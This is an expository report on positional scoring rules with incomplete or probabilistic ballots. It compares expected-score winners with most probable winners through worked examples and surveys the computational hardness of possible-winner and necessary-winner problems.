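# Choosing one winner from incomplete or probabilistic rankings with positional scoring rules

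## Rankings, points and missing information

Under a positional scoring rule, every voter ranks the candidates, each place in a ranking earns a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Such rules are also used outside elections. In Formula One, each race is treated as a voter that ranks the drivers. In the Eurovision Song Contest, juries and the public rank the songs, and a song gets 12 points for first place, 10 for second, 8 for third and then one point fewer per place down to 1. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives both examples. The points are a choice, and Formula One has changed them. A win was worth nine points from 1961 to 1990 and ten from 1991 to 2002, while the values of the lower places stayed the same, so winning a race counted for more.

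Positional scoring rules assume that every voter ranks all the candidates. They don't specify how to choose a winner when rankings are incomplete or known only as probabilities. Graham-Squire, Jones and McCune (2024) point out in *New fairness criteria for truncated ballots in multi-winner ranked-choice elections* that voters in real elections often rank only some of the candidates, although much of the theory assumes that they rank them all. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026), which deals with electing whole committees, notes that complete rankings are unrealistic when there are many candidates, and that results can differ greatly depending on how incomplete ballots are treated. In other settings nobody has voted, and the only information available is the probability that a given person would rank the candidates in a particular way.

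### Scoring a complete election

A candidate is any option that voters choose among, such as a politician, a film or a course of action. A ranking lists all the candidates from best to worst without ties, and a profile is the collection of all voters' ballots in one election. With *m* candidates, a scoring rule is defined by a list of *m* numbers called its score vector. Each voter who ranks a candidate in place *j* gives it the *j*-th number as points. The numbers never increase from one place to the next, and the first must be larger than the last, because otherwise all candidates would tie in every election. Candidates that share the highest total are joint winners.

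| Rule | Score vector | Effect of one ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (1, 0, …, 0) | one point for the favourite |
| Veto | (1, …, 1, 0) | one point for everyone except the candidate in last place |
| *k*-approval | *k* ones, then zeros | one point for each of the top *k* |
| Borda | (*m*−1, *m*−2, …, 1, 0) | one point for every candidate ranked below |

Plurality is therefore 1-approval, and veto is (*m*−1)-approval.

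A small election from Ping and Stoyanovich (2023), in *Most Expected Winner*, has three voters and four candidates. Ann and Dave both rank Biden first, then Sanders, Weld and Trump. Bob has exactly the reverse order: Trump, Weld, Sanders, Biden. Under plurality Biden gets two points, Trump one, and the others nothing. Under the Borda rule the vector is (3, 2, 1, 0), and the totals are:

- Biden: 3 + 0 + 3 = 6
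- Sanders: 2 + 1 + 2 = 5
- Weld: 1 + 2 + 1 = 4
- Trump: 0 + 3 + 0 = 3

Biden wins both times, but Trump comes second under plurality and last under Borda. Under veto, Sanders and Weld would tie for first because nobody ranks either of them last, so the winner depends on the score vector even when the rankings are complete.

### A Borda total as a count of pairwise preferences

Under the Borda rule a candidate in place *j* receives *m* − *j* points, and *m* − *j* is also the number of candidates below it. Each point thus stands for one comparison that the voter has settled in the candidate's favour. Write N(x, y) for the number of voters who rank x above y. Adding up the points over all voters gives

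B(x) = the sum of N(x, y) over every other candidate y.

In the election above, two of the three voters rank Biden above each of his three rivals, so the total is again 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has a larger example with 21 voters. Three rank the candidates A, B, C, D; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A. Each row of the table below shows how many voters prefer that row's candidate to each of the others.

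| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| B | 13 | – | 10 | 21 | 44 |
| C | 13 | 11 | – | 14 | 38 |
| D | 13 | 0 | 7 | – | 20 |

Counting by places gives the same numbers. For instance, B has seven first places, nine second places and five third places, so it gets 3 × 7 + 2 × 9 + 1 × 5 = 44 points.

The Borda rule elects B here, although C is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers C to each other candidate in a one-to-one comparison. C beats B by only 11 votes to 10. B overtakes C in the Borda count because all 21 voters prefer B to D, and larger margins of victory add more points. Plurality would elect A, with eight first places, even though 13 voters rank A last. Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed in the eighteenth century about whether a candidate like B or one like C has the better claim to win,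 and the question is still disputed.

Borda scores also appear in two rescaled forms, both of which keep the candidates in the same order. Dividing a candidate's total by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives the share of voters who prefer that candidate to a rival, averaged over the rivals. This average is 44/63, or about 0.70, for B and about 0.60 for C, and its mean over all candidates is always one half. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) uses centred scores, which sum to zero over all candidates. B's centred score is the sum of its margins of victory and defeat, 5 − 1 + 21 = 25.

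According to *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022), Borda is the only positional method whose outcomes depend only on how many voters prefer each candidate to each other one. Plurality, for example, can give different results when these pairwise counts are the same. If one voter ranks the candidates a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, every pair splits one to one, and a and c tie under plurality. If the ballots are instead b, a, c and c, a, b, every pair still splits one to one, but b and c tie. Someone who knows only the pairwise counts can therefore work out every Borda total, but cannot in general tell who wins under plurality.

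### Ballots with gaps

A partial order is a ballot that orders some pairs of candidates and leaves others unordered. No candidate is above itself, and if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c. A completion of a partial order is a full ranking that agrees with everything in it. A completion of a profile consists of one completion for each voter.

Ping and Stoyanovich then remove one comparison from Ann's ballot. Ann still ranks both Biden and Sanders above Weld, and Weld above Trump, but she no longer orders Biden and Sanders, so her ballot has two completions. If she ranks Biden first, the Borda totals don't change and Biden beats Sanders by 6 to 5. If she ranks Sanders first, Sanders beats Biden by 6 to 5, so the missing comparison decides the winner. Weld and Trump get 4 and 3 points in both cases.

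The number of ways to complete a profile grows quickly as more preferences are missing. *Computational Social Choice Meets Databases* (Kimelfeld, Kolaitis and Stoyanovich, 2018) gives an example in which two voters each leave one pair of candidates unordered. This makes four completed profiles, and plurality yields a different set of winners in each. A single voter who has expressed no preference among ten candidates has 3,628,800 completions.

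Most incomplete ballots take one of a few regular forms. Take five candidates, a to e:

- A top-few ballot ranks the favourites and stops. If a voter lists a and then b, with the rest somewhere below, there are six completions.
- A ballot with tied groups sorts the candidates into levels without ordering them inside a level, as star ratings do. With a and b on the upper level and c, d and e on the lower one, there are twelve.
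- A chain orders only some of the candidates and leaves the others out. If a voter ranks a above b above c, then d and e can stand anywhere, and there are twenty.

Some rankings combine tied groups with unranked items. For example, a viewer who gives stars only to the films they have seen sorts those films into tied groups and gives no information about the rest.

A ballot that lists only some of the candidates can be read as a top-few ballot or as a chain. *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) describes both readings. Voting theorists often treat the unranked candidates as tied at the bottom, which means each has lost to every listed candidate. The alternative is to treat each unranked candidate as not comparable with any other candidate, which means it has lost to nobody. A voter who leaves out a candidate from dislike and a voter who has never heard of that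 candidate may hand in identical ballots, so the choice between the readings has to rest on something other than the ballot.

### Uncertain preferences and unrecorded ones

Ann's ballot may lack a comparison between Biden and Sanders for either of two reasons. She may have a definite preference that the ballot had no room for, for example because it allowed voters only to tick the candidates they approve of, or to rank at most a fixed number of them. Or her preference may be unsettled, so that she would put Biden first on some days and Sanders on others. Ping and Stoyanovich call the first uncertainty in the observation of preferences and the second uncertainty in their generation. A better ballot would resolve only the first, because a voter with unsettled preferences has no fixed ranking to record. The same voter can have both kinds of uncertainty.

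A probability distribution over completions can represent either kind of missing information. The probabilities describe the voter's own tendencies if the voter is unsettled, and what an outsider has reason to believe if the preference is unrecorded. When there is earlier information as well as a ballot, Ping and Stoyanovich combine the two by conditioning. This sets the probability of every ranking that contradicts the ballot to zero and scales up the others in proportion. Suppose past data gave Ann a probability of 0.30 of ranking Biden, Sanders, Weld, Trump, and 0.10 of ranking Sanders, Biden, Weld, Trump, with the remaining 0.60 spread over other orders. Her partial ballot rules out the other orders, so dividing 0.30 and 0.10 by their sum gives the two remaining rankings probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

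Ping and Stoyanovich calculate the probability of a whole profile by multiplying the probabilities of the individual rankings, which assumes that voters vote independently. A distribution over completions does not cover uncertainty about which voters will turn up. *Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters* (Imber and Kimelfeld, 2021) studies this uncertainty when every ranking is known in full.

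Most research on partial ballots assumes that all completions are equally likely. This is convenient when no other data exist, but it is an assumption about voters that, as Ping and Stoyanovich themselves note, may not hold in practice. It is also stronger than it looks. If a voter has ranked a above b and said nothing about c, the possible completions are c, a, b; a, c, b; and a, b, c. Treating these as equally likely means that the voter ranks c first with probability one third and prefers c to b with probability two thirds. Nothing on the ballot supports either number, and if c is a film that the voter passed over for lack of interest, both are probably too high. In the three-voter election, the assumption gives Biden and Sanders an equal chance of winning, since each wins in one of two equally likely completions. With the same ballots and the invented past data above, Biden wins with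 probability 0.75.

When the rankings are uncertain, each candidate has a range of possible totals with probabilities attached, so the rule of electing the highest scorer does not by itself determine a winner. The group could identify the candidates who win in at least one completion of the rankings (the possible winners) or in every completion (the necessary winners), but there may be several possible winners and no necessary winner. A group with one post to fill therefore needs a more selective standard. It could choose the expected-score winner, who has the highest average score when completions are weighted by their probability, or the most probable winner, who is most likely to win once every ranking is filled in. These may be different candidates, so the group must decide which standard to use.

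## Two small elections in which the likeliest winner is not the highest expected scorer

Once every completion has a probability, there are two natural ways to average over completions. Let P stand for a completed profile, Pr(P) for its probability and s(c, P) for the points that candidate c collects in it. The expected score of c is

E(c) = the sum of Pr(P) × s(c, P) over all completions P,

and the probability that c wins is

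W(c) = the sum of Pr(P) over the completions P in which no candidate has more points than c.

The expected-score winner is the candidate with the highest E, and the most probable winner is the candidate with the highest W. Here, W counts a shared first place as a full win. Ping and Stoyanovich proposed the expected-score winner and took the most probable winner from earlier work that assumed equally likely completions.

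The two criteria often agree. With the invented past data about Ann, Biden is the most probable winner and also has the highest expected Borda total, at 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 = 5.75, against 5.25 for Sanders.

Expected scores have a convenient property that winning probabilities lack. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so E(c) can also be written voter by voter:

The expected score E(c) of candidate c is the sum, over all voters and all places j, of Pr(the voter ranks c in place j) × (the points for place j).

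Each term in this formula involves only one voter, whereas whether c wins depends on all the ballots together. Procaccia and Shah's *Optimal Aggregation of Uncertain Preferences* uses the same property to find the collective ranking that is expected to disagree with the voters' actual rankings on the fewest pairs of candidates. It shows that each voter only needs to answer questions of the form "how likely is it that you prefer x to y?" Those answers are also enough to compute expected Borda scores, because a Borda total is a count of pairwise preferences.

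### Two voters under plurality

Ping and Stoyanovich give an example with candidates a, b and c and two voters, x and y, who vote independently. Voter x casts the ranking abc (a first, then b, then c) with probability 0.7 and bac with probability 0.3. Voter y casts bca or cba with probability 0.5 each. There are four completions.

| x casts | y casts | Probability | Plurality winners |
|---|---|---|---|
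| abc | bca | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | a and b |
| abc | cba | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | a and c |
| bac | bca | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | b |
| bac | cba | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | b and c |

Only x ever ranks a first, so E(a) = 0.7. Candidate b gets 0.3 from x and 0.5 from y, so E(b) = 0.8. Since E(c) = 0.5, b has the highest expected score. Adding the probabilities of the rows in which each candidate wins or shares the win gives W(a) = 0.7, W(b) = 0.65 and W(c) = 0.5, so the most probable winner is a.

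The disagreement comes entirely from the ties. Candidate a never wins alone: in both completions where a comes first, it has one vote and so does somebody else. Candidate b is the only one who ever wins outright. If the post can go to only one person, a tie has to be broken, and *Optimal Voting* (2026) lists two common ways of doing this. One uses a fixed order of the candidates, which favours some of them over others. The other picks one of the tied candidates at random, with equal chances. Under the random method the chances of taking the post are:

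- a: 0.35/2 + 0.35/2 = 0.35
- b: 0.35/2 + 0.15 + 0.15/2 = 0.40
- c: 0.35/2 + 0.15/2 = 0.25

Now b is both the expected-score winner and the most probable winner. If a fixed order breaks ties, the winning probabilities depend heavily on that order. When ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet, a wins with probability 0.7. When they go to the one who comes last, a never wins, and b and c each win with probability 0.5.

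When ties are broken at random, the two criteria always agree in a two-voter plurality election. If both voters name the same candidate, that candidate has two points and wins. If they name different candidates, each of the two has one point and wins with probability one half. In both cases a candidate's chance of winning is half its number of points, so W is half of E. *Optimal Voting* also studies a randomised scoring rule that elects each candidate with probability proportional to its score. Under that rule the two criteria agree for any number of voters. Under the ordinary rule, which always elects the top scorer, they can disagree when there are more than two voters.

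### Three voters and no ties

The criteria can disagree even with three voters and two candidates, where a tie is impossible. In an example invented for this report, one voter is certain to back a, and each of the other two independently backs a with probability 0.26 and b with probability 0.74.

Candidate a's expected score is 1 + 0.26 + 0.26 = 1.52 of the three votes and b's is 1.48, so a is the expected-score winner. But a wins the election only if at least one of the two uncertain voters backs a. Both back b with probability 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.5476, so b wins with that probability and a wins with probability 0.4524.

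Candidate a loses by 2 votes to 1 with probability 0.5476, wins by 2 to 1 with probability 0.3848, and wins by 3 to 0 with probability 0.0676. A unanimous win adds more to a's expected score than a narrow win does, but no more to its probability of winning. Candidate b can never win by more than one vote. A candidate who wins by large margins and loses by narrow ones will do better on expected score than on the probability of winning.

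Replacing each voter's ballot with their most likely one and counting as usual gives one vote for a and two for b, but this treats a preference held with probability 0.74 as certain. Procaccia and Shah prove that ignoring uncertainty in this way can lead to moderately or severely suboptimal results for their own objective, which is to find a ranking with as few expected disagreements as possible.

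Adding voters who have no preference can change the most probable winner. Suppose six more people join the three voters, and each picks a or b by tossing a coin. They add three expected votes to each candidate, so a still leads on expected score, by 4.52 to 4.48. But a's probability of winning rises from 0.452 to 0.501, and the most probable winner changes from b to a. A voter who is equally likely to cast any ranking adds the same amount to every candidate's expected score under any scoring rule, so such voters can never change the expected-score winner.

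### A candidate with the highest expected score that never wins

The likeliest winner and the highest expected scorer can differ even more sharply. In another example from Ping and Stoyanovich, which uses the Borda rule, a single voter ranks four candidates as bacd, cabd or dabc, each with probability 1/3.

| | Points under bacd | Points under cabd | Points under dabc | Expected score | Probability of winning |
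|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

Candidate a has the highest expected score and comes second in every completion. It is not even a possible winner.

The obvious objection to electing a is that completing the ballots, even if only in thought, is meant to find out whom the voters would elect. This voter has one of three rankings, and a is not first in any of them. The voter would therefore prefer someone else, and the same rule applied to the full ranking would elect someone else. Any of the other three candidates could be the right winner.

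Somebody who has to choose before the ranking is known can only pick a, b, c or d, not "the voter's favourite". Picking b gives the voter their first choice one time in three and their third choice otherwise. Picking d gives them their first choice equally often, but their last choice otherwise. Picking a always gives them their second choice, which makes it the best compromise before the ranking is known, even though it will not look like the best choice afterwards. Ping and Stoyanovich also object that choosing the most probable winner ignores all the completions in which a candidate does not win, which puts some candidates at a disadvantage.

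How good the reply is depends on the points. Candidate b comes first in one ranking and third in the other two, so a has the higher expected score only if three times the points for second place exceed the points for first place plus twice the points for third. Under Borda, a wins by 6 to 5. If a first place were worth 5 points instead of 3, b would win by 7 to 6. When a single voter's ranking is known, the top candidate wins under both (3, 2, 1, 0) and (5, 2, 1, 0). When the ranking is uncertain, the two vectors can produce different winners, because the result also depends on how much worse a second place is than a first. *Optimal Voting* describes the standard score vectors as intended to reflect normative ideas of the correct score for each rank. Someone who thinks the points reflect what each rank is worth to the voter therefore has a reason to elect a, but someone who regards them as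 a counting convention would need a further reason.

Expected scores also distinguish between candidates that have no chance of winning. Suppose the only voter is known to rank a above b, and b above both c and d. Under the Borda rule, a gets 3 points and b gets 2 in both completions, while c and d each have an expected score of half a point. The winning probabilities are 1 for a and 0 for the others, as Ping and Stoyanovich point out, so they give no reason to prefer b to d if a withdraws.

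### Regret, pooled ballots and necessary winners

Ping and Stoyanovich show that two other definitions of the winner also select the candidate with the highest expected score. The proofs are short and don't require the voters to be independent.

The first definition uses regret. If the group elects w and the completed profile turns out to be P, the regret is the number of points by which w falls short of the top score:

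regret(w, P) = M(P) − s(w, P), where M(P) is the highest score of any candidate in P.

Averaging over completions gives

expected regret of w = (the sum of Pr(P) × M(P) over all completions P) − E(w).

The first term is the same whichever candidate the group elects. The expected regret is therefore smallest exactly when E(w) is largest. In the one-voter Borda example M(P) is always 3, so the expected regret is 1 for a, 4/3 for b, 5/3 for c and 2 for d. (Minimax regret, a different criterion, looks at the worst completion instead of the average.)

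The most probable winner also minimises an expected loss, but a cruder one. This loss is 0 if the elected candidate would have won and 1 otherwise, regardless of how far behind they are, so the expected loss from electing w is 1 − W(w). In the three-voter election, electing a is a mistake with probability 0.5476, but always by one vote, so the expected regret is 0.5476. Electing b is a mistake less often, with probability 0.4524, but in some of those cases b would have lost by three votes, so the expected regret is higher, at 0.3848 × 1 + 0.0676 × 3 = 0.5876.

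The second definition uses one large election that pools the ballots from every completion and weights each ballot by the probability of its completion. A candidate's score in this election is the sum of Pr(P) × s(c, P), which is E(c) by definition, so the winner is the expected-score winner. In the two-voter plurality example, the four completions have probabilities in the ratio 7 : 7 : 3 : 3. Taking 7, 7, 3 and 3 copies of them gives 40 ballots, of which 16 rank b first, 14 rank a first and 10 rank c first. Dividing these counts by 20, the number of copies, gives the expected scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5.

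Pooling has the same effect as splitting each voter's ballot, so voter x contributes seven tenths of a ballot for abc and three tenths for bac. This gives a reason to choose the expected-score winner without treating points as a measure of value. If a group accepts a scoring rule as a fair way to combine the views of many people who disagree, it can accept the same rule for combining the views that one unsettled person might hold. The analogy is weaker when the voter has a definite ranking that the ballot failed to record, because then most of the fractions stand for views that nobody holds.

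The criteria cannot conflict when there is a necessary winner. If w wins or shares the win in every completion, then s(w, P) ≥ s(c, P) for every rival c and every P. Multiplying each inequality by Pr(P) and adding them gives E(w) ≥ E(c). Equality requires c to tie with w in every completion that has positive probability, so c shares the win in all of those. Since W(w) = 1, a necessary winner is also a most probable winner.

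Replacing plurality with the Borda rule makes the two-voter election an example of this. Candidate b wins alone in three of the completions and ties with a and c in the fourth, where the ballots are abc and cba. The expected Borda scores are 2.8 for b, 1.7 for a and 1.5 for c. The converse does not hold, because in the one-voter election the candidate with the highest expected score wins in no completion.

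### Large electorates

The disagreements so far all come from very small elections. If the voters are independent and one candidate is clearly ahead on average, the criteria select the same candidate once the electorate is large enough.

Let w be the expected-score winner, c a rival, and n the number of voters. For each voter, subtract the points given to c from those given to w. This difference lies between −R and R, where R is the gap between the points for first and last place. Let d be the expected difference, averaged over the voters, so that w's expected lead over c is nd points.

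Hoeffding's inequality is a standard result about sums of independent quantities that each lie in a known range. It states that the probability of the sum falling short of its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/S), where S is the sum of the squared widths of the ranges. Here each range has width 2R, so S = 4nR². Candidate w finishes level with c or behind it only if the total lead falls short of its expected value by at least nd. Setting t = nd gives

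Pr(w finishes level with c or behind) ≤ exp(−2n²d²/4nR²) = exp(−nd²/2R²).

Under plurality, R = 1. In a two-candidate election, an average lead of d = 0.05 corresponds to expected vote shares of 52.5 and 47.5 per cent. The bound is exp(−1.25), or about 0.29, with 1,000 voters, and exp(−12.5), or about 0.0000037, with 10,000 voters.

The bound is cautious. If each of 1,000 voters backs w with probability 0.525, the actual chance that w fails to come out ahead is about 6 per cent. With more than two candidates, the probability that w fails to beat all its rivals is at most the sum of the bounds for each rival. If that sum is below one half, w wins alone with a probability above one half, so nobody else can be the most probable winner. At 1,000 voters, one rival trailing by 0.05 satisfies this condition, but two such rivals give a sum of 0.57, so the bound no longer shows that w is the most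 probable winner. At 10,000 voters, the condition holds even with a hundred such rivals.

The bound depends on d and R only through their ratio. Under the Borda rule with four candidates, R is 3, so with an average lead of 0.05 points it takes nine times as many voters to reach the same bound as when R is 1. The lead per voter must also not shrink as the electorate grows. If it falls in proportion to 1/√n, nd² stays constant and the bound never improves.

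Suppose that several groups like the one in the three-voter election vote together, so that a third of the voters are certain to back a and each of the others backs a with probability 0.26. Candidate a's expected share stays at 50.7 per cent, but its probability of winning rises from 0.452 with one group to 0.490 with three groups (nine voters), 0.504 with five (fifteen voters) and about 0.85 with 1,001. With five groups, a is both the highest expected scorer and the likeliest winner.

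Procaccia and Shah apply the same inequality to a sampling problem. Putting each pairwise question to a random sample of voters is enough to find, with high confidence, a ranking close to the best one. The size of that sample does not depend on the total number of voters.

### When voters move together

The argument from large numbers assumes that voters are independent. The voter-by-voter formula for E(c) does not need this assumption, because it uses only each voter's own probabilities. Any correlation between voters therefore leaves expected scores unchanged, but it can greatly change winning probabilities.

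In the three-voter election, keep each uncertain voter's probability of backing a at 0.26 and vary only how the two votes go together:

| How the two uncertain voters are related | Expected votes for a | Probability that a wins |
|---|---|---|
| They always vote the same way | 1.52 | 0.26 |
| They vote independently | 1.52 | 0.452 |
| They never both back a | 1.52 | 0.52 |

In the last case, the probability that exactly one of them backs a is 0.52, and a needs only one. The expected-score winner is a in all three rows, but the most probable winner is b in the first two and a in the third.

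The likeliest winner and the highest expected scorer can differ even in a large electorate. Suppose a piece of news comes out before polling day with probability 0.6. Each voter backs a with probability 0.45 if it comes out and 0.65 if it does not. Overall, each voter backs a with probability 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.53, so a has the highest expected score. But in a large electorate a almost always loses if the news comes out, so its probability of winning approaches 0.4 as the number of voters grows. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the overall probabilities of 0.53 because the votes are independent only once it is known whether the news came out. Forecasting the winner therefore requires a model of what voters have in common as well as how each is likely to vote.

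### Forecasting a result and making a choice

The two criteria suit different tasks. The probability of winning is the right one for forecasting who will win an election that is not yet complete. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* (2014) calculates each candidate's probability of victory when it is uncertain which voters will take part or which candidates will stand. Imber and Kimelfeld also study winning probabilities when turnout is uncertain. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) recommends that pollsters publish such probabilities next to the candidate who leads in the poll. It treats a candidate above 95 per cent as a highly likely winner and one below 5 per cent as out of the running, and it warns against reducing a figure such as 70 per cent to a yes or no. In the one-voter Borda election, candidate a has the highest expected score but is certain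 to lose, so the expected-score winner is no use as a forecast.

The expected score is better suited to a decision that has to be made now and will not be followed by a fuller count. Procaccia and Shah mention friends choosing a restaurant or a film without enough information to be sure of their own preferences. The friends care about how well the chosen option is likely to serve the group. If the points measure that, the option with the highest expected score is the best choice.

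For some decisions, though, the probability of winning is the better guide. Suppose an office has lost some of the ballots from a finished election and wants to declare the winner that the full count would have produced. A declaration that is wrong by one vote is as wrong as one that is off by a thousand, and the loss function behind the most probable winner likewise treats all wrong winners alike. The choice between the two criteria therefore depends first on whether the missing rankings already determine a result that somebody is obliged to respect, or are evidence about what would be good for the voters.

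The most probable winner and the expected-score winner are both easy to confuse with the candidate a randomly chosen voter is most likely to rank first. The probability that a random voter ranks candidate c first is the average of the individual voters' probabilities of doing so, which equals c's expected plurality score divided by the number of voters. The candidate most likely to be ranked first is therefore the expected-score winner under plurality, but need not be under another rule. In the one-voter Borda election, a has the highest expected score but is never ranked first. The candidate most likely to be ranked first also need not be the most probable winner. In the three-voter election, a random voter ranks a first with probability 0.507, but a wins with probability only 0.452.

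In a large electorate, the three criteria can give very different numbers even when they all name the same candidate. *Surprise in Elections* (2018) shows that in a two-candidate election with many voters, the candidate with support above one half wins with high probability. *Modelling election dynamics and the impact of disinformation* (2019) gives the example of a candidate with 51 per cent support. As the uncertainty about the future vote disappears, that candidate's probability of winning approaches one, while the probability that a random voter supports the candidate remains 0.51.

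## A ballot with only some comparisons: who can win, who must win, and what is hard to compute

The examples so far listed each voter's possible rankings and their probabilities. A ballot that is only a partial order has no such list, so it has to be worked out from the comparisons. For example, if a voter prefers a to c, b to c and b to d, and has said nothing about the other three pairs, five of the 24 rankings of four candidates agree with the ballot. The table shows each candidate's Borda points in these five rankings.

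| Completion | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcd | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| abdc | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| bacd | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| badc | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| bdac | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If all five completions are equally likely, b is first with probability 3/5 and a with probability 2/5. The averages also follow from pairwise comparisons. Candidate a is above c in all five completions, above d in four and above b in two, so its average is 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2. The voter never compared a with d, but a is usually above d because c must be below a and b must be above d.

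Some conclusions need no probabilities. If this is the only voter, a and b are the possible winners under the Borda rule, and there is no necessary winner. Under 2-approval, b gets a point in every completion, so it is a necessary winner. Under veto, c or d is always last, so a and b are both necessary winners. Kathrin Konczak and Jérôme Lang introduced the notions of possible and necessary winners in 2005 (Chakraborty, Delemazure and colleagues, 2020, *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners*).

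### Testing whether a candidate must win

A candidate x is not a necessary winner if any rival finishes ahead of it in at least one completion, so it is enough to test the rivals one at a time. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer used this observation to build a fast algorithm, which Chakraborty and colleagues describe and speed up.

For each rival y, the algorithm completes every ballot in the way that is best for y relative to x. There are two cases:

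- If the ballot does not place x above y, then y goes as high and x as low as the other comparisons allow.
- If the ballot does place x above y, the candidates that must stand between them stay there, and the algorithm slides the whole block up or down to where x's advantage in points is smallest. The position matters under rules with uneven steps, such as Eurovision's, where first place is worth two points more than second but ninth only one more than tenth.

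The algorithm then adds up y's leads over all ballots. If the sum is positive for any rival, x is not a necessary winner.

Suppose a second voter, with the full ranking b, a, d, c, joins the first, and the group uses the Borda rule. Candidate a can lead b by at most one point on the first ballot and trails b by one point on the second, so a can at best tie with b. Candidates c and d are behind b on both ballots. So b is now a necessary winner, although the first voter may still prefer a. This check takes time polynomial in the numbers of voters and candidates, and it works for every positional scoring rule whose points are easy to compute.

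### Testing whether a candidate can win

A possible winner has to match or beat all its rivals in the same completion, so testing them separately is no longer enough. The smallest version of Lu and Boutilier's example in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* has five voters and uses 2-approval. Two of the ballots give b two points in total, and a and c one each. The other three ballots can never give b a point, and each must give one to a or to c. b finishes ahead of a if all three of these points go to c, and ahead of c if they all go to a. But either a or c must receive at least two of them, for a total of at least three, so b cannot win.

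Under plurality, this kind of conflict is easy to resolve. The favoured candidate is placed first on every ballot that allows it. It remains to check whether the other ballots can each be given a possible first-place candidate so that no rival gets more first places than the favoured candidate. This is a standard network flow problem, like assigning tasks to workers who can each take only so many, and fast algorithms exist for it. A similar method works for veto.

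The problem is NP-complete for nearly all other scoring rules. A proposed completion is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly, and a fast method would also solve thousands of other problems for which none is known. Konczak and Lang had claimed that the problem was easy under every scoring rule. Xia and Conitzer corrected this by proving it NP-complete for a class of rules that includes Borda. Betzler and Dorn (2009), in *Towards a Dichotomy for the Possible Winner Problem in Elections*, then settled the question for all pure rules except (2, 1, …, 1, 0), which gives two points for first place, none for last and one for everything in between. A rule is pure if the score vector for *m* candidates is the vector for *m* − 1 candidates with one more value inserted, which is true of all the rules in common use. Baumeister and Rothe (2018), in *Taking the Final Step to a Full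 Dichotomy*, proved that the remaining rule is hard as well, a result they first announced in 2010. Plurality and veto are therefore the only easy pure rules.

### Why filling the gaps is a hard allocation problem

The hardness proofs by Betzler and Dorn and by Baumeister and Rothe construct elections in the same way. The favoured candidate has a fixed place on every incomplete ballot, so its total is known. The complete ballots then determine how many more points each rival can collect without overtaking it. The remaining places on the incomplete ballots must be assigned so that no rival exceeds its limit.

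Under (2, 1, …, 1, 0), only the first and last places matter. A rival allowed an average of at most one point per ballot can take a first place only if it also takes a last place on another ballot. Baumeister and Rothe use this to encode the hitting set problem, which is to decide, given a list of committees, whether at most *k* people can be chosen so that every committee includes at least one of them.

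In their election, each person has a candidate that must come last on some ballot. Exactly *k* ballots offer a last place without side effects, and the chosen people are those whose candidates take these places. Everyone else's candidate must come last on a ballot where it displaces another candidate. The displaced candidate gets one point more than it would have in last place, so a first place on the next ballot would put it over its points allowance, and another candidate must take that first place. These forced placements continue until they use up all the first places that the allowances leave for that person's candidates. Each committee also has a ballot, whose first place must go to a candidate that represents one of the committee's members and can take it without exceeding its allowance. Only chosen people still have such candidates, so the favoured candidate can win exactly when every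 committee has a chosen member.

Even very small gaps can make the problem hard. *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information* (Dey and Misra, 2016) measures the gaps by the number of undecided pairs on each ballot. Under Borda, the problem is easy if every ballot has at most one undecided pair and NP-complete if ballots may have two. For *k*-approval with *k* above 1, it is easy with up to three undecided pairs per ballot and NP-complete with four. Rules with steps of different sizes, such as Eurovision's points, are hard with a single undecided pair per ballot. The form of the gaps also matters. If voters sort the candidates into tied groups, 2-approval becomes easy but Borda stays hard. If voters rank only some candidates and say nothing about the rest, the classification is the same as for arbitrary partial orders.

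All these results concern the worst case and assume that the number of candidates can grow without limit. With a fixed number of candidates, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Chakraborty and colleagues translated it into integer linear programs, a standard form for optimisation problems with whole-number variables. Many of the programs were too large for a leading commercial solver to load or took too long to solve. The team then added quick tests that settle most candidates beforehand, and found that the method scaled well on real and synthetic election data.

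### Voters with positions on issues

A partial order can have very many completions, but far fewer rankings are possible if preferences come from positions on issues. *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese, 2025) studies elections in which every candidate's position is known, but each voter's position on an issue is known only to lie in some interval. Voters rank candidates from nearest to farthest.

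With a single issue, such as a left–right scale, a voter's ranking changes only when their position passes the midpoint between two candidates. Four candidates have six midpoints, so at most seven of the 24 rankings can occur. Shachnai and colleagues show that, in this setting, an algorithm can find the possible winners in polynomial time under any rule that gives points to only the top places, if the number of those places doesn't depend on the number of candidates. Eurovision uses such a rule, and so does the vote for the NBA's most valuable player, which gives 10, 7, 5, 3 and 1 points.

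The proof turns the election into a scheduling problem. The candidates, in order from left to right, become time slots. A voter's top *k* candidates are neighbours on the line, so each voter becomes a job that runs for *k* consecutive slots. The points the voter gives a candidate become the number of machines the job uses in that slot. The voter's interval determines how early or late the job can run, and the limit on machines keeps every candidate's total below a chosen level.

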